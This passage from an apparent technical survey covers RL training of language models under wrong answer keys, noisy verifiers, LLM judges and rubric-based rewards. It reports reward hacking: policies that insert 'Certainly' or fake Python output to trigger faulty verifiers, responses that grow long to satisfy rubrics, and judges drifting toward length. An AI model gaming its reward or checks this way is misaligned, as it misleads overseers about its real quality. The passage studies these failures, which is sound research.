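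This experiment is closer to ordinary practice than the one with entirely wrong keys, and it shows that the problem is not limited to small Qwen models. Its main weakness is that the corrected training and test sets may share conventions, such as how to read an ambiguous question, so some of the advantage could come from learning those conventions.

### How a wrong key changes an update

Some wrong keys do more harm than others, as a small example shows. Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for a question, of which three match the wrong key, two are correct, and three give other wrong answers. The rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so each match gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and every other rollout gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77.

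| Rollouts | Advantage with this wrong key | Advantage with the correct key | Advantage with a key that no rollout matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that match the wrong key | +1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Two that are truly correct | −0.77 | +1.73 | 0 |
| Three with other wrong answers | −0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |

When the answer key is wrong, the update makes the correct answer less likely, unless no rollout matches the key, in which case the policy learns nothing from the question.

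*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of key active and inactive noisy labels. It defines an inactive label as a wrong answer to which the policy assigns zero probability. In practice the difference is one of degree, because language models assign almost every string some probability. An answer the policy produces 10% of the time will appear in 57% of groups of eight rollouts, and one it produces 1% of the time will appear in 8%.

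A wrong key can lower accuracy even if rollouts rarely match it. Zhu and Kang also trained with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting policy's. Most groups probably contained no match. If one rollout in a group of 16 matches by accident, however, its advantage is +3.87, while the others get −0.26 each. Such updates could teach the policy to guess plausible numbers, though Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

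Yang and colleagues compared inactive and active labels directly on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 800 mathematics problems. For inactive labels, they replaced the answer keys with strings that the model was unlikely to produce. For active labels, they chose a wrong answer from the policy's own rollouts, so the wrong key could change as the policy changed. Active labels are therefore harsher than ordinary mistakes in a data set, which stay the same and may stop matching any of the policy's answers as it improves.

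The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The starting policy scored 24.8. The columns marked "refined" show the results of a method for replacing suspect keys.

| Share of keys wrong | Inactive | Inactive, refined | Active | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
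| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With inactive labels, the policy still improved by more than 11 points when only 80 of the 800 keys were correct. Active labels did almost as little harm on these benchmarks when 50% or 70% of the keys were wrong, but at 90% the policy ended below its starting score. On three other benchmarks, mostly about science and general knowledge, the difference already appeared at 70%, where the average score was 54.7 with inactive labels and 46.7 with active ones.

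### Replacing suspect keys during training

At first, the policy improved almost as fast on problems with wrong answer keys as on those with correct ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the policy using the same parameters for all problems, so that a method it learns from a correctly keyed problem also helps on similar problems with wrong keys.

They express the balance as a condition. Let ρ be the share of wrong keys, and let G and H be the average sizes of the advantages from correct and wrong keys. The strength with which learning carries over from correctly keyed problems to the others is γ. On wrongly keyed problems, the correct answer gains on the wrong one as long as

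γ(1 − ρ)G > ρH

which means that ρ must be below γG/(γG + H). If G and H are equal, the limit is one third for γ = 0.5 and two thirds for γ = 2. No single share of wrong keys is therefore safe for every model, since γ depends on what the model already knows and on how much the problems have in common.

The refinement method uses the early progress to find better keys. In each pass over the data, it records the policy's most common answer to each problem and the share of rollouts that give it. After about five passes, it replaces the key with the current most common answer if that answer has been the most common in more passes than any other, and if a straight line fitted to the recorded shares rises by more than 0.05 per pass. For example, shares of 2/8, 3/8, 3/8, 4/8 and 5/8 have a slope of 0.0875, which meets the slope condition.

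With half the labels wrong and active, more than 90% of the answers chosen this way were correct, and the average score rose from 35.5 to 41.9. But this gain depended heavily on the settings. Changing the slope threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the score to 35.4, and changing it to 0.075 reduced it to 36.8. A shorter or longer initial period gave at most 37.1. The refined policy also scored higher with 50% active labels than with 30%, which is hard to explain except by chance. On a model with 8 billion parameters, refinement added only 1.2 points with active labels and 0.3 with inactive ones. Refinement probably helps, but by less than the best result suggests.

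It also depends on the policy's most common answer becoming correct. With 90% active labels, refinement left the policy at 25.1, about where it began.

### Differences between model families

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about some models. They trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems, replacing a share of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer among 96 responses. With up to 30% of answers wrong, most models did about as well as with correct ones. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of answers wrong. Llama models began to degrade at 50%, as did Qwen models on artificial graph puzzles, which are rare in ordinary training text.

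Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same whatever share of the answer keys was wrong, so it learned the wrong answers as easily as the right ones. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained on only eight problems, all with correct answer keys. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps to come within 1% of its highest training reward, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302, but Llama improved much less on new problems.

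They attribute this to memorisation. A language-model judge found that Llama's mathematical reasoning often did not support its final answer, even when that answer was right. Llama's responses were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration does not explain its weaker results.

An intervention on Llama supports the idea that earlier training matters more than the model family. Rahman and colleagues trained the basic 3-billion-parameter Llama on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. After this preparation, the model improved substantially in reinforcement learning even with 70% of keys wrong. When it was prepared with only the worked reasoning, it did not improve meaningfully under the same noise. The full preparation may have increased γ in Yang and colleagues' condition, so that each correct key helped with more of the other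 problems, but neither team measured this.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Zhu and Kang compare the policy with one trained on correct keys, while Rahman and colleagues mostly ask whether it still improves on its starting point. If a policy starts at 40% and reaches 70% with noisy keys but would have reached 75% with correct ones, it has lost 5 points by the first standard and gained 30 by the second.

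The share of correct keys matters too. With 70% of 2,048 keys wrong, 614 are still right, whereas Zhu and Kang's main test had almost none. Qwen may need very few correct keys. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from eight correctly keyed problems, at least as much as it had gained from 2,048 problems by the same step. If a handful of correct keys can produce most of the available gain, tolerance of 70% wrong keys is less surprising. It is also weak evidence about harder skills that a policy has to learn from many examples.

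The problems also differed. Rahman and colleagues used only problems that the starting policy solved in between 1 and 15 of 16 attempts, spread evenly over that range. The policy could therefore already produce the correct answer to every problem, and often produced it more frequently than the wrong key. The set that Zhu and Kang cleaned contains only problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong. Its wrong keys matched more rollouts from the start, and there were fewer correct rollouts to counteract them.

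Rahman and colleagues also report no check of their wrong keys comparable to Zhu and Kang's. They compared responses with the stored answers using the same kind of program that had missed equivalent answers before. If 16.4% of their wrong keys were also correct, the true share of wrong keys would be about 59%, not the nominal 70%. They required the policy to match the stored answer sometimes, which probably removed some of these correct keys, so the true share could be closer to 70%.

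Zhu and Kang optimised harder than Rahman and colleagues, using a learning rate five times as high and no KL penalty instead of a small one. However, they went through their data only three times, compared with about 15 times in the other study, so each wrong answer key had fewer chances to affect the model. No experiment has yet varied these settings one at a time on the same problems.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson and Huang, 2026) offers a more general explanation. In a typical batch, nearly all of the change in the policy's output on a prompt comes from other prompts, and less than 1% comes from the prompt's own update. A wrong key therefore matters mainly if its error pushes the policy in the same direction as errors on other prompts. In their measurements, randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, while flipping the same share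 according to a common rule destroyed it.

This fits several of the results. When some keys are correct, those keys all reward sound reasoning, while the effects of unrelated wrong answers largely cancel out. When every key is wrong, the rewarded rollouts may mainly share a readable final answer, which would explain why Zhu and Kang's wrong keys did no better than a format reward.

Human mistakes may follow shared patterns more than a model's wrong answers do. If annotators misunderstand a database column, for example, they may write the same kind of faulty query for many questions, and a policy can learn the misunderstanding as a rule. That could help explain the large losses on BIRD, but Zhu and Kang did not measure how often the errors in its queries follow shared patterns.

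## Verifiers that err at random, and errors that do no harm

A wrong answer key causes the same error every time, but verifiers can also err at random. For example, a test may time out on a busy machine, or a judge may reject a response that it would accept on a second try. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) measures how much of this noise training can tolerate.

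They trained models to write short Python programs, using 374 problems from a public collection called MBPP, and kept 90 others for validation. Each problem has three unit tests, which run the program on a given input and check its output. The reward is the share of tests the program passes, and a response without a code block gets −0.25. Validation always used the real test results, so noise affected only training.

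With 16 rollouts per problem and three tests each, a group has 48 pass-or-fail results. Plesner and colleagues reversed these results with probability p in four patterns:

- each of the 48 results separately
- all three results of one rollout together
- one test's results for all 16 rollouts together
- all 48 results together

The noise was redrawn each time a problem came up. The table shows Qwen3 8B's scores when whole groups were reversed. Each score averages two evaluations late in training, over three to six runs. Before training, the model scored 0.487.

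| Groups reversed | Validation score | Difference from clean training (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss was under 1 point at noise levels up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%. The confidence intervals include losses of almost 3 points at 20% noise and more than 4 at 5%. They also reflect only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty for new problems is greater. Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold, a more cautious claim than their title.

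At 40% noise, the policy became less reliable than after clean training but could still solve as many problems. Its chance of passing all three tests in one attempt peaked at 0.756, compared with 0.814 after clean training, but with 16 attempts both policies reached 0.894.

### Why reversed groups leave a useful signal

Suppose that every response in a group contains code. Reversing all the test results turns each reward rᵢ into 1 − rᵢ. The mean becomes 1 − mean(r) and the standard deviation stays the same, so the new advantage is

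[(1 − rᵢ) − (1 − mean(r))] / std(r) = −(rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) = −Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the clean advantage. The group keeps its clean advantages with probability 1 − p and gets the opposite ones with probability p, so the expected advantage is

(1 − p)Aᵢ + p(−Aᵢ) = (1 − 2p)Aᵢ

With 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains. In the spider example, the three right answers had an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. With 20% noise, these average +0.35 and −1.04, so the update still favours "eight". The policy can make up for the weaker signal with more training steps, so it need not lose 40% of its improvement. At 40% noise, only a fifth of the signal remains, and at 50% none does.

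The formula is exact only for a fixed group and before clipping. Once a token's probability moves beyond the clipping range, PPO-style training clips updates with positive and negative advantages differently, so a reversed update no longer exactly cancels a correct one.

The penalty for missing code also breaks the symmetry, because the noise never changed it. When the noise flips rewards of 1, 0 and −0.25, they become 0, 1 and −0.25, so the response without code still comes last. The policy therefore learns to include a code block even with 50% noise. Early responses often ran out of space before finishing, so some of the improvement in these runs may come from learning to finish an answer. The surviving records do not show how much came from this and how much from better programming.

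The derivation does not hold if the errors are fixed. If the verdicts on the same 20% of problems were reversed throughout training, the advantages on those problems would be −Aᵢ on every pass, with no correct verdicts to offset them. The policy could then improve on those problems only through what it learned from the other problems, as with wrong answer keys.

### Errors that differ between rollouts

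The next table compares the four patterns at 10% noise. Most of the noisy scores come from only one or two runs.

| Results reversed together | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all rollouts | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One rollout, for all tests | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

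Errors that differed between rollouts lowered performance by 2 to 5 points, while errors shared by the whole group lowered it by at most 1.5. All four error patterns give a program with true reward r the same expected reward, p + (1 − 2p)r. But GRPO compares the rollouts in a group with one another, so errors that affect only some of them create false differences.

Suppose that all 16 programs in a group are right and the reward is 1 or 0. Reversing the rewards of the whole group gives every program 0, and there is no update because the rewards are all the same. If each rollout has its own 10% chance of an error, at least one right program gets 0 in 81% of groups. If exactly one does, its advantage is −3.87. These penalties are random and average out in the long run, but they add large, useless updates. The problem grows as the policy improves, because more groups are entirely right.

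Rare successes also lose more of their signal. If only one program in 16 is right, its clean advantage is +3.87. It keeps 80% of this on average with 10% noise on whole groups, but only about 59% with 10% noise on each rollout, mainly because an average of 1.5 wrong programs also pass and share the credit.

Real verifiers probably fall between these patterns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt. Part of that correlation may arise because some prompts are harder to check than others.

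Noise shared by the whole group can take different forms at the same error rate. In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues drew false acceptances and false rejections separately for each group. If each has a probability of 20%, the group keeps its correct results 64% of the time and gets reversed results 4% of the time. In the remaining 32%, every program gets the same score and there is no update. The expected advantage is 60% of the clean one, the same as when a single draw reverses all the results, but reversals are one-fifth as frequent.

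This design cannot show which kind of error is worse, because swapping the two error rates changes nothing. Gupta and Joshi report a study of code generation that could distinguish their effects. With the same total error rate, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without noise.

### Language models as verifiers

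Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B's validation score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the validation score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, although the judge's scores kept rising. Clean training peaked at 0.900 on average.

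In the run with the smaller judge, one curve shows the judge's scores on training problems and the other shows real test results on validation problems. The curves look like over-optimisation, but they are not directly comparable.

Both judges accepted over 90% of the right programs, but the smaller one had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of the programs it accepted were right. Precision depends on the policy as well as the judge, so this difference doesn't show that false acceptances caused the worse result. A judge that accepts 95% of right programs and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 98% when 90% of the programs are right, and 83% when half are. The smaller judge was grading a weaker policy, which would lower its precision even if the two judges were equally good.

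A fair comparison would have both judges grade the same programs. Each judge also had only one run, and the judges may have differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as how many. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how accurate a judge needs to be.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In the experiments above, errors were something for training to survive. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors make no difference and a few even help. They analyse a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. It stores a number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If learning about one answer has no direct effect on the logits of others, policy-gradient training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

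π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score.

An error in scoring an answer y is usually benign if π(y), the probability that the policy gives that answer, is close to zero. An error that leaves a poor answer's score below V is also usually benign, because training still makes the answer less likely. Scoring a bad answer above the best one is harmful, because the policy can learn to prefer the bad answer.

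Scoring errors can also help when a mediocre answer is common and the best answer is rare. The table combines scores from one of Shang and colleagues' simulations with invented probabilities. "Push" is the rate at which the logit changes.

| Answer | Starting probability | True score | Push with true scores | Push if the mediocre answer scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.004 | +0.020 |
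| Mediocre | 90% | 0.8 | +0.144 | −0.018 |
| Bad | 9% | −1 | −0.148 | −0.002 |

With true scores, the mediocre answer gets 40 times as much push as the best one. Its probability grows at the expense of the others, so the best answer at first becomes less likely despite having the highest score. Once nearly all responses are mediocre, V is close to 0.8 and the best answer's push is only about 0.2 times its tiny probability, so training stalls for a long time. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gets a positive push, and the policy moves straight towards it.

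The same trap can occur when a verifier wrongly gives a middling score to a common bad answer. Training can stall at that answer even though the best answer still scores higher.

Shang and colleagues prove that the trap can delay progress by any amount of time if q, the starting probability of the best answer, is small enough. As q shrinks, the time to reach near-best quality grows at least as fast as q^(−14/13) with true scores and at most as fast as 1/q with the beneficial error. But the guaranteed ratio between these times grows only as q^(−1/13), so q would have to become ten trillion times smaller for the ratio to grow tenfold. The case for a severe slowdown therefore depends more on their simulations, which show long stalls.

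The benefit also depends on how closely the answers are related. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it can help the policy learn the best one, and scoring it −1 may keep the policy from ever reaching the best answer.

GRPO weakens the trap in one respect, because a single best answer among 15 mediocre ones gets an advantage of +3.87 however small the gap in score. But the group has to contain the best answer, and if each sample has a 1% chance of being that answer, only 15% of groups of 16 will contain it.

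Shang and colleagues found a similar trap when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a designer cannot choose between the rewards by difficulty alone.

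### Why ranking accuracy predicts training results poorly

Ranking accuracy, the measure developers usually use to judge a reward model, is a poor guide to the policy the model will produce. It measures how often the model scores the preferred response above the rejected ones. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the paper's new accuracy benchmark produced similarly good policies under PPO. The policies were significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed.

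Judges with similar benchmark accuracy can also produce different results. *R-Align* (2026) compares two such judges, each used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed.

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, including harmless ones. Suppose the policy's responses score 2.0 on average, and a reward model gives a preferred response 0.5 and a rejected one 1.0. The order is wrong, but training discourages both responses. If the scores were 2.5 and 3.0, training would encourage both, and the worse one more strongly. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy that ignores a wrong order if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average.

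They tested this measure by training four language models with each of 13 reward models and measuring the improvement with a gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, two unrelated measures would show a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction about 18% of the time. Giving less weight to responses that the policy was unlikely to produce did not consistently help.

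Much of the problem is therefore separate from whether mistakes are harmful or benign. Rankings do not show how much better one response is than another. Benchmarks may also lack the kinds of responses that the policy produces during training. In the same experiments, accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was a much worse predictor of the improvement than accuracy on examples from the training set.

### What an error rate leaves out

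If a verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is right, its error rates determine how much signal is left on average. Let FPR be the share of wrong responses it accepts and FNR the share of right responses it rejects. The difference in expected reward between a right and a wrong response is then

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which equals 1 − 2p when both rates are p. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7. Learning should go in the right direction while J is positive and in the wrong direction when it is negative.

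Even for random errors, J does not determine the result. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed for only 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

Error rates are much less informative when the policy can learn to trigger the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums with decimals and gave the verifier a different fault in each run. The table shows the percentage of new sums that the trained models solved on the first attempt.

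| Verifier's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With the "Certainly" fault, the policy put "Certainly" before mostly correct arithmetic. Nearly every response got full marks, so there was little reward left to gain by improving further. With the "python" fault, the policy wrote imitation code with invented results. The outcome depends on how common the triggering behaviour is at the start of training and whether it tends to occur with correct answers. The "python" fault was benign for an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python", and that model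 trained normally.

A verifier with a lower initial error rate can produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies trained with it ended up worse. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-rejection rate began close to 100%, but it only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

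An error rate measured before training describes only the starting policy's responses. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and probing model-based verifiers for inputs that fool them.

Occasionally using a reliable verifier can also help. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step mostly removed the lasting losses from the "Certainly" and near-miss faults, while the "python" fault required one at every second step. In most cases the policy still learned to trigger the fault, but it also reasoned correctly.

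## Rubrics and comparisons built from a reference answer

An answer check needs a short final answer, which many questions, such as how to treat a patient, do not have. A developer with a good reference answer to such a question can still use it without rewarding responses for matching its wording. The developer can either turn the reference into a rubric that a judge applies to each response, or ask a judge whether the response is better than the reference.

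### One medical question, two rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The calculation in the reference answer is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky. A language model turned this answer into seven criteria.

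| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 |
| Pitfall: gives the full amount without mentioning the risks | −1 |

The simplest reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Ignoring the pitfall, a response that makes all of the reference's points scores 22/22 however it is worded. The bare answer "150 mEq" scores 5/22, and a response that does everything else but recommends 390 mEq, half the calculated amount, scores 17/22. If the reference were wrong and 390 mEq were the right dose, the correct response would still lose five points.

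In the comparison method, the judge sees the question, the reference and the response, and gives 1 if the response is better than the reference and 0 otherwise. A copy of the reference scores 0, but a response that gives the same dose and also says when to repeat the blood test could score 1. If the reference dose were wrong, the verdict would depend on whether the judge could recognise the correct one. The reference also has to be about as good as the policy's responses, because GRPO gets no training signal if every rollout beats the reference or none does.

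### What a reference adds to a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 other conversations from the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini judged the rollouts.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against the reference | 31.7% |
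| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the reference to the model that wrote the rubrics added 3.9 points. Having a better model, GPT-4o, write the rubrics without references made up part of that difference, with a score of 34.2%. Differences of about a point may be noise, because what appears to be the fourth row's recipe scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments.

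In the main comparison, which used a larger training set, GPT-4o-mini also graded the test responses, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could have scored well. Rubrics also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that leaves little room for a judge's opinion, by up to 7% relative to ratings without a reference.

A rubric can also require things that the reference does not contain. For one chemistry question, the whole reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The language model wrote seven criteria for it, including one that requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled word copied from the question.

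### Rating responses by similarity to the reference

In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards by training Qwen3-4B-Base with each on the same set of about 100,000 questions. A language model had written the questions, reference answers and rubrics from web documents. The last column below excludes IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like format, length and keywords.

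| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no reference or rubric | 44.43 | 34.20 | 49.53 | 52.08 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 45.97 | 45.66 | 51.79 | 52.81 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 10.54 | 46.25 | 52.20 |
| A rubric for each question | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.69 | 52.32 |

Similarity to the reference gave the best HealthBench score but the lowest average, entirely because of its IFEval score. Li and colleagues suggest that good medical answers need specific facts and warnings, which a strong reference is likely to contain. On IFEval, a response succeeds by following the instructions, and resembling a particular answer does not help. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results. A policy that has learned to produce a typical reference answer could easily ignore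 a request for exactly three bullet points.

The question-specific rubrics had the lowest HealthBench score of the four in the study by Li and colleagues, but clearly beat direct comparison with the reference in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. Gunjal and colleagues took their training questions from HealthBench, while Li and colleagues used questions on many subjects. The policies and judges also differed, so the two studies do not show which reward is better for medical answers.

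### Asking whether the response is better

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used comparison with reference answers to train a chatbot for emotional support, where no answer is simply correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, and the team deliberately chose ones it had rated 3 out of 5. They also removed prompts on which the policy already consistently beat the reference.

They tested the value of a reference with a different scorer, the 72-billion-parameter reward model WorldPM. It had chosen the better response in 98% of test pairs, but when used for training, it soon rewarded length regardless of content. Scoring against a strong reference delayed this reward hacking but did not prevent it. Reward and response length began to rise sharply after about 4,000 samples when the policy trained on WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the response was better than the reference,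 compared with about 3,000 when it trained on WorldPM's raw score.

This may be because comparing responses with a reference doesn't change their ranking. If the probability comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, as is usual for such models, it rises with the gap between the response's score and the reference's. All rollouts for a prompt share one reference, so their order stays the same, and a long, empty response that outscored a good one before still does. The formula only shrinks the gaps between responses far above the reference. Scores 3 and 4 points above it become probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98, and GRPO can widen that small gap again.

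Rounding the probability to a win or a loss also delayed the problem. A policy then gains nothing from beating the reference by a wider margin. Reward did not jump suddenly in the run that used the team's own judge, a language model that reads both texts and reasons about them. That run also included a second reward for sounding human, so it does not isolate the judge's benefit.

### Verifiers that credit too much

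A model can over-optimise a rubric because the verifier credits criteria that a response does not meet, or because the criteria leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rubrics that language models had generated from reference responses. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B.

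To estimate true quality, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses against the same rubrics. On the untrained policy's responses, the strong verifier matched the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak verifier matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%.

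The panel is an imperfect standard. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against human experts' verdicts on macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The strong verifier scored about 80, in the same range as the panel's members, and the weak one scored about 75.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

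The share of new credits that are false can rise even if their number doesn't. If the verifier newly credits 100 criteria correctly and 64 wrongly, the false share is 39%. If the policy then improves more slowly and the correct credits drop to 34, 64 wrong ones make up 65%. The overall scores are better evidence of over-optimisation. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's own score kept rising almost to the end.

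The score on HealthBench, which was not used in this training, similarly rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% at step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues say that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but these figures give about 20%.) With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The first curve has the same shape as Gao's, but the decline was small, and the policy still ended well above its starting point.

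Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel scores, but the share of their new credits that were false also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. A more capable policy therefore did not make up for the weak verifier.

The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the verifier accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. On the bicarbonate question, this would mean giving credit for the calculation when the criterion also required the reduced dose. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the response only implied or did not fully support. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

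Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using the panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to give those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what rubrics require. In all four runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the weak verifier's score did not indicate this peak.

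### Failures that remain with a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubrics themselves by having the panel compare two medical policies, the starting policy and the one trained from it with the strong verifier. The three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

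| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require accuracy or forbid a fault carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it might mislead or ramble. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met more of the criteria for including things (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

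The evidence that responses became worse overall is less certain. The judges were told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and the factual correctness scale used the number of false claims, so a longer response with the same error rate would lose marks. As responses met more of the criteria for including specific content, they tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not change. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, although the trained policy scored much higher on the physicians' criteria. No human compared the two policies' responses, so it is unclear how many patients or doctors would prefer the shorter ones.

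A stronger verifier still limited the decline in quality. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with the strong verifier and 1.65 with the weak one.

### Rubrics that change during training

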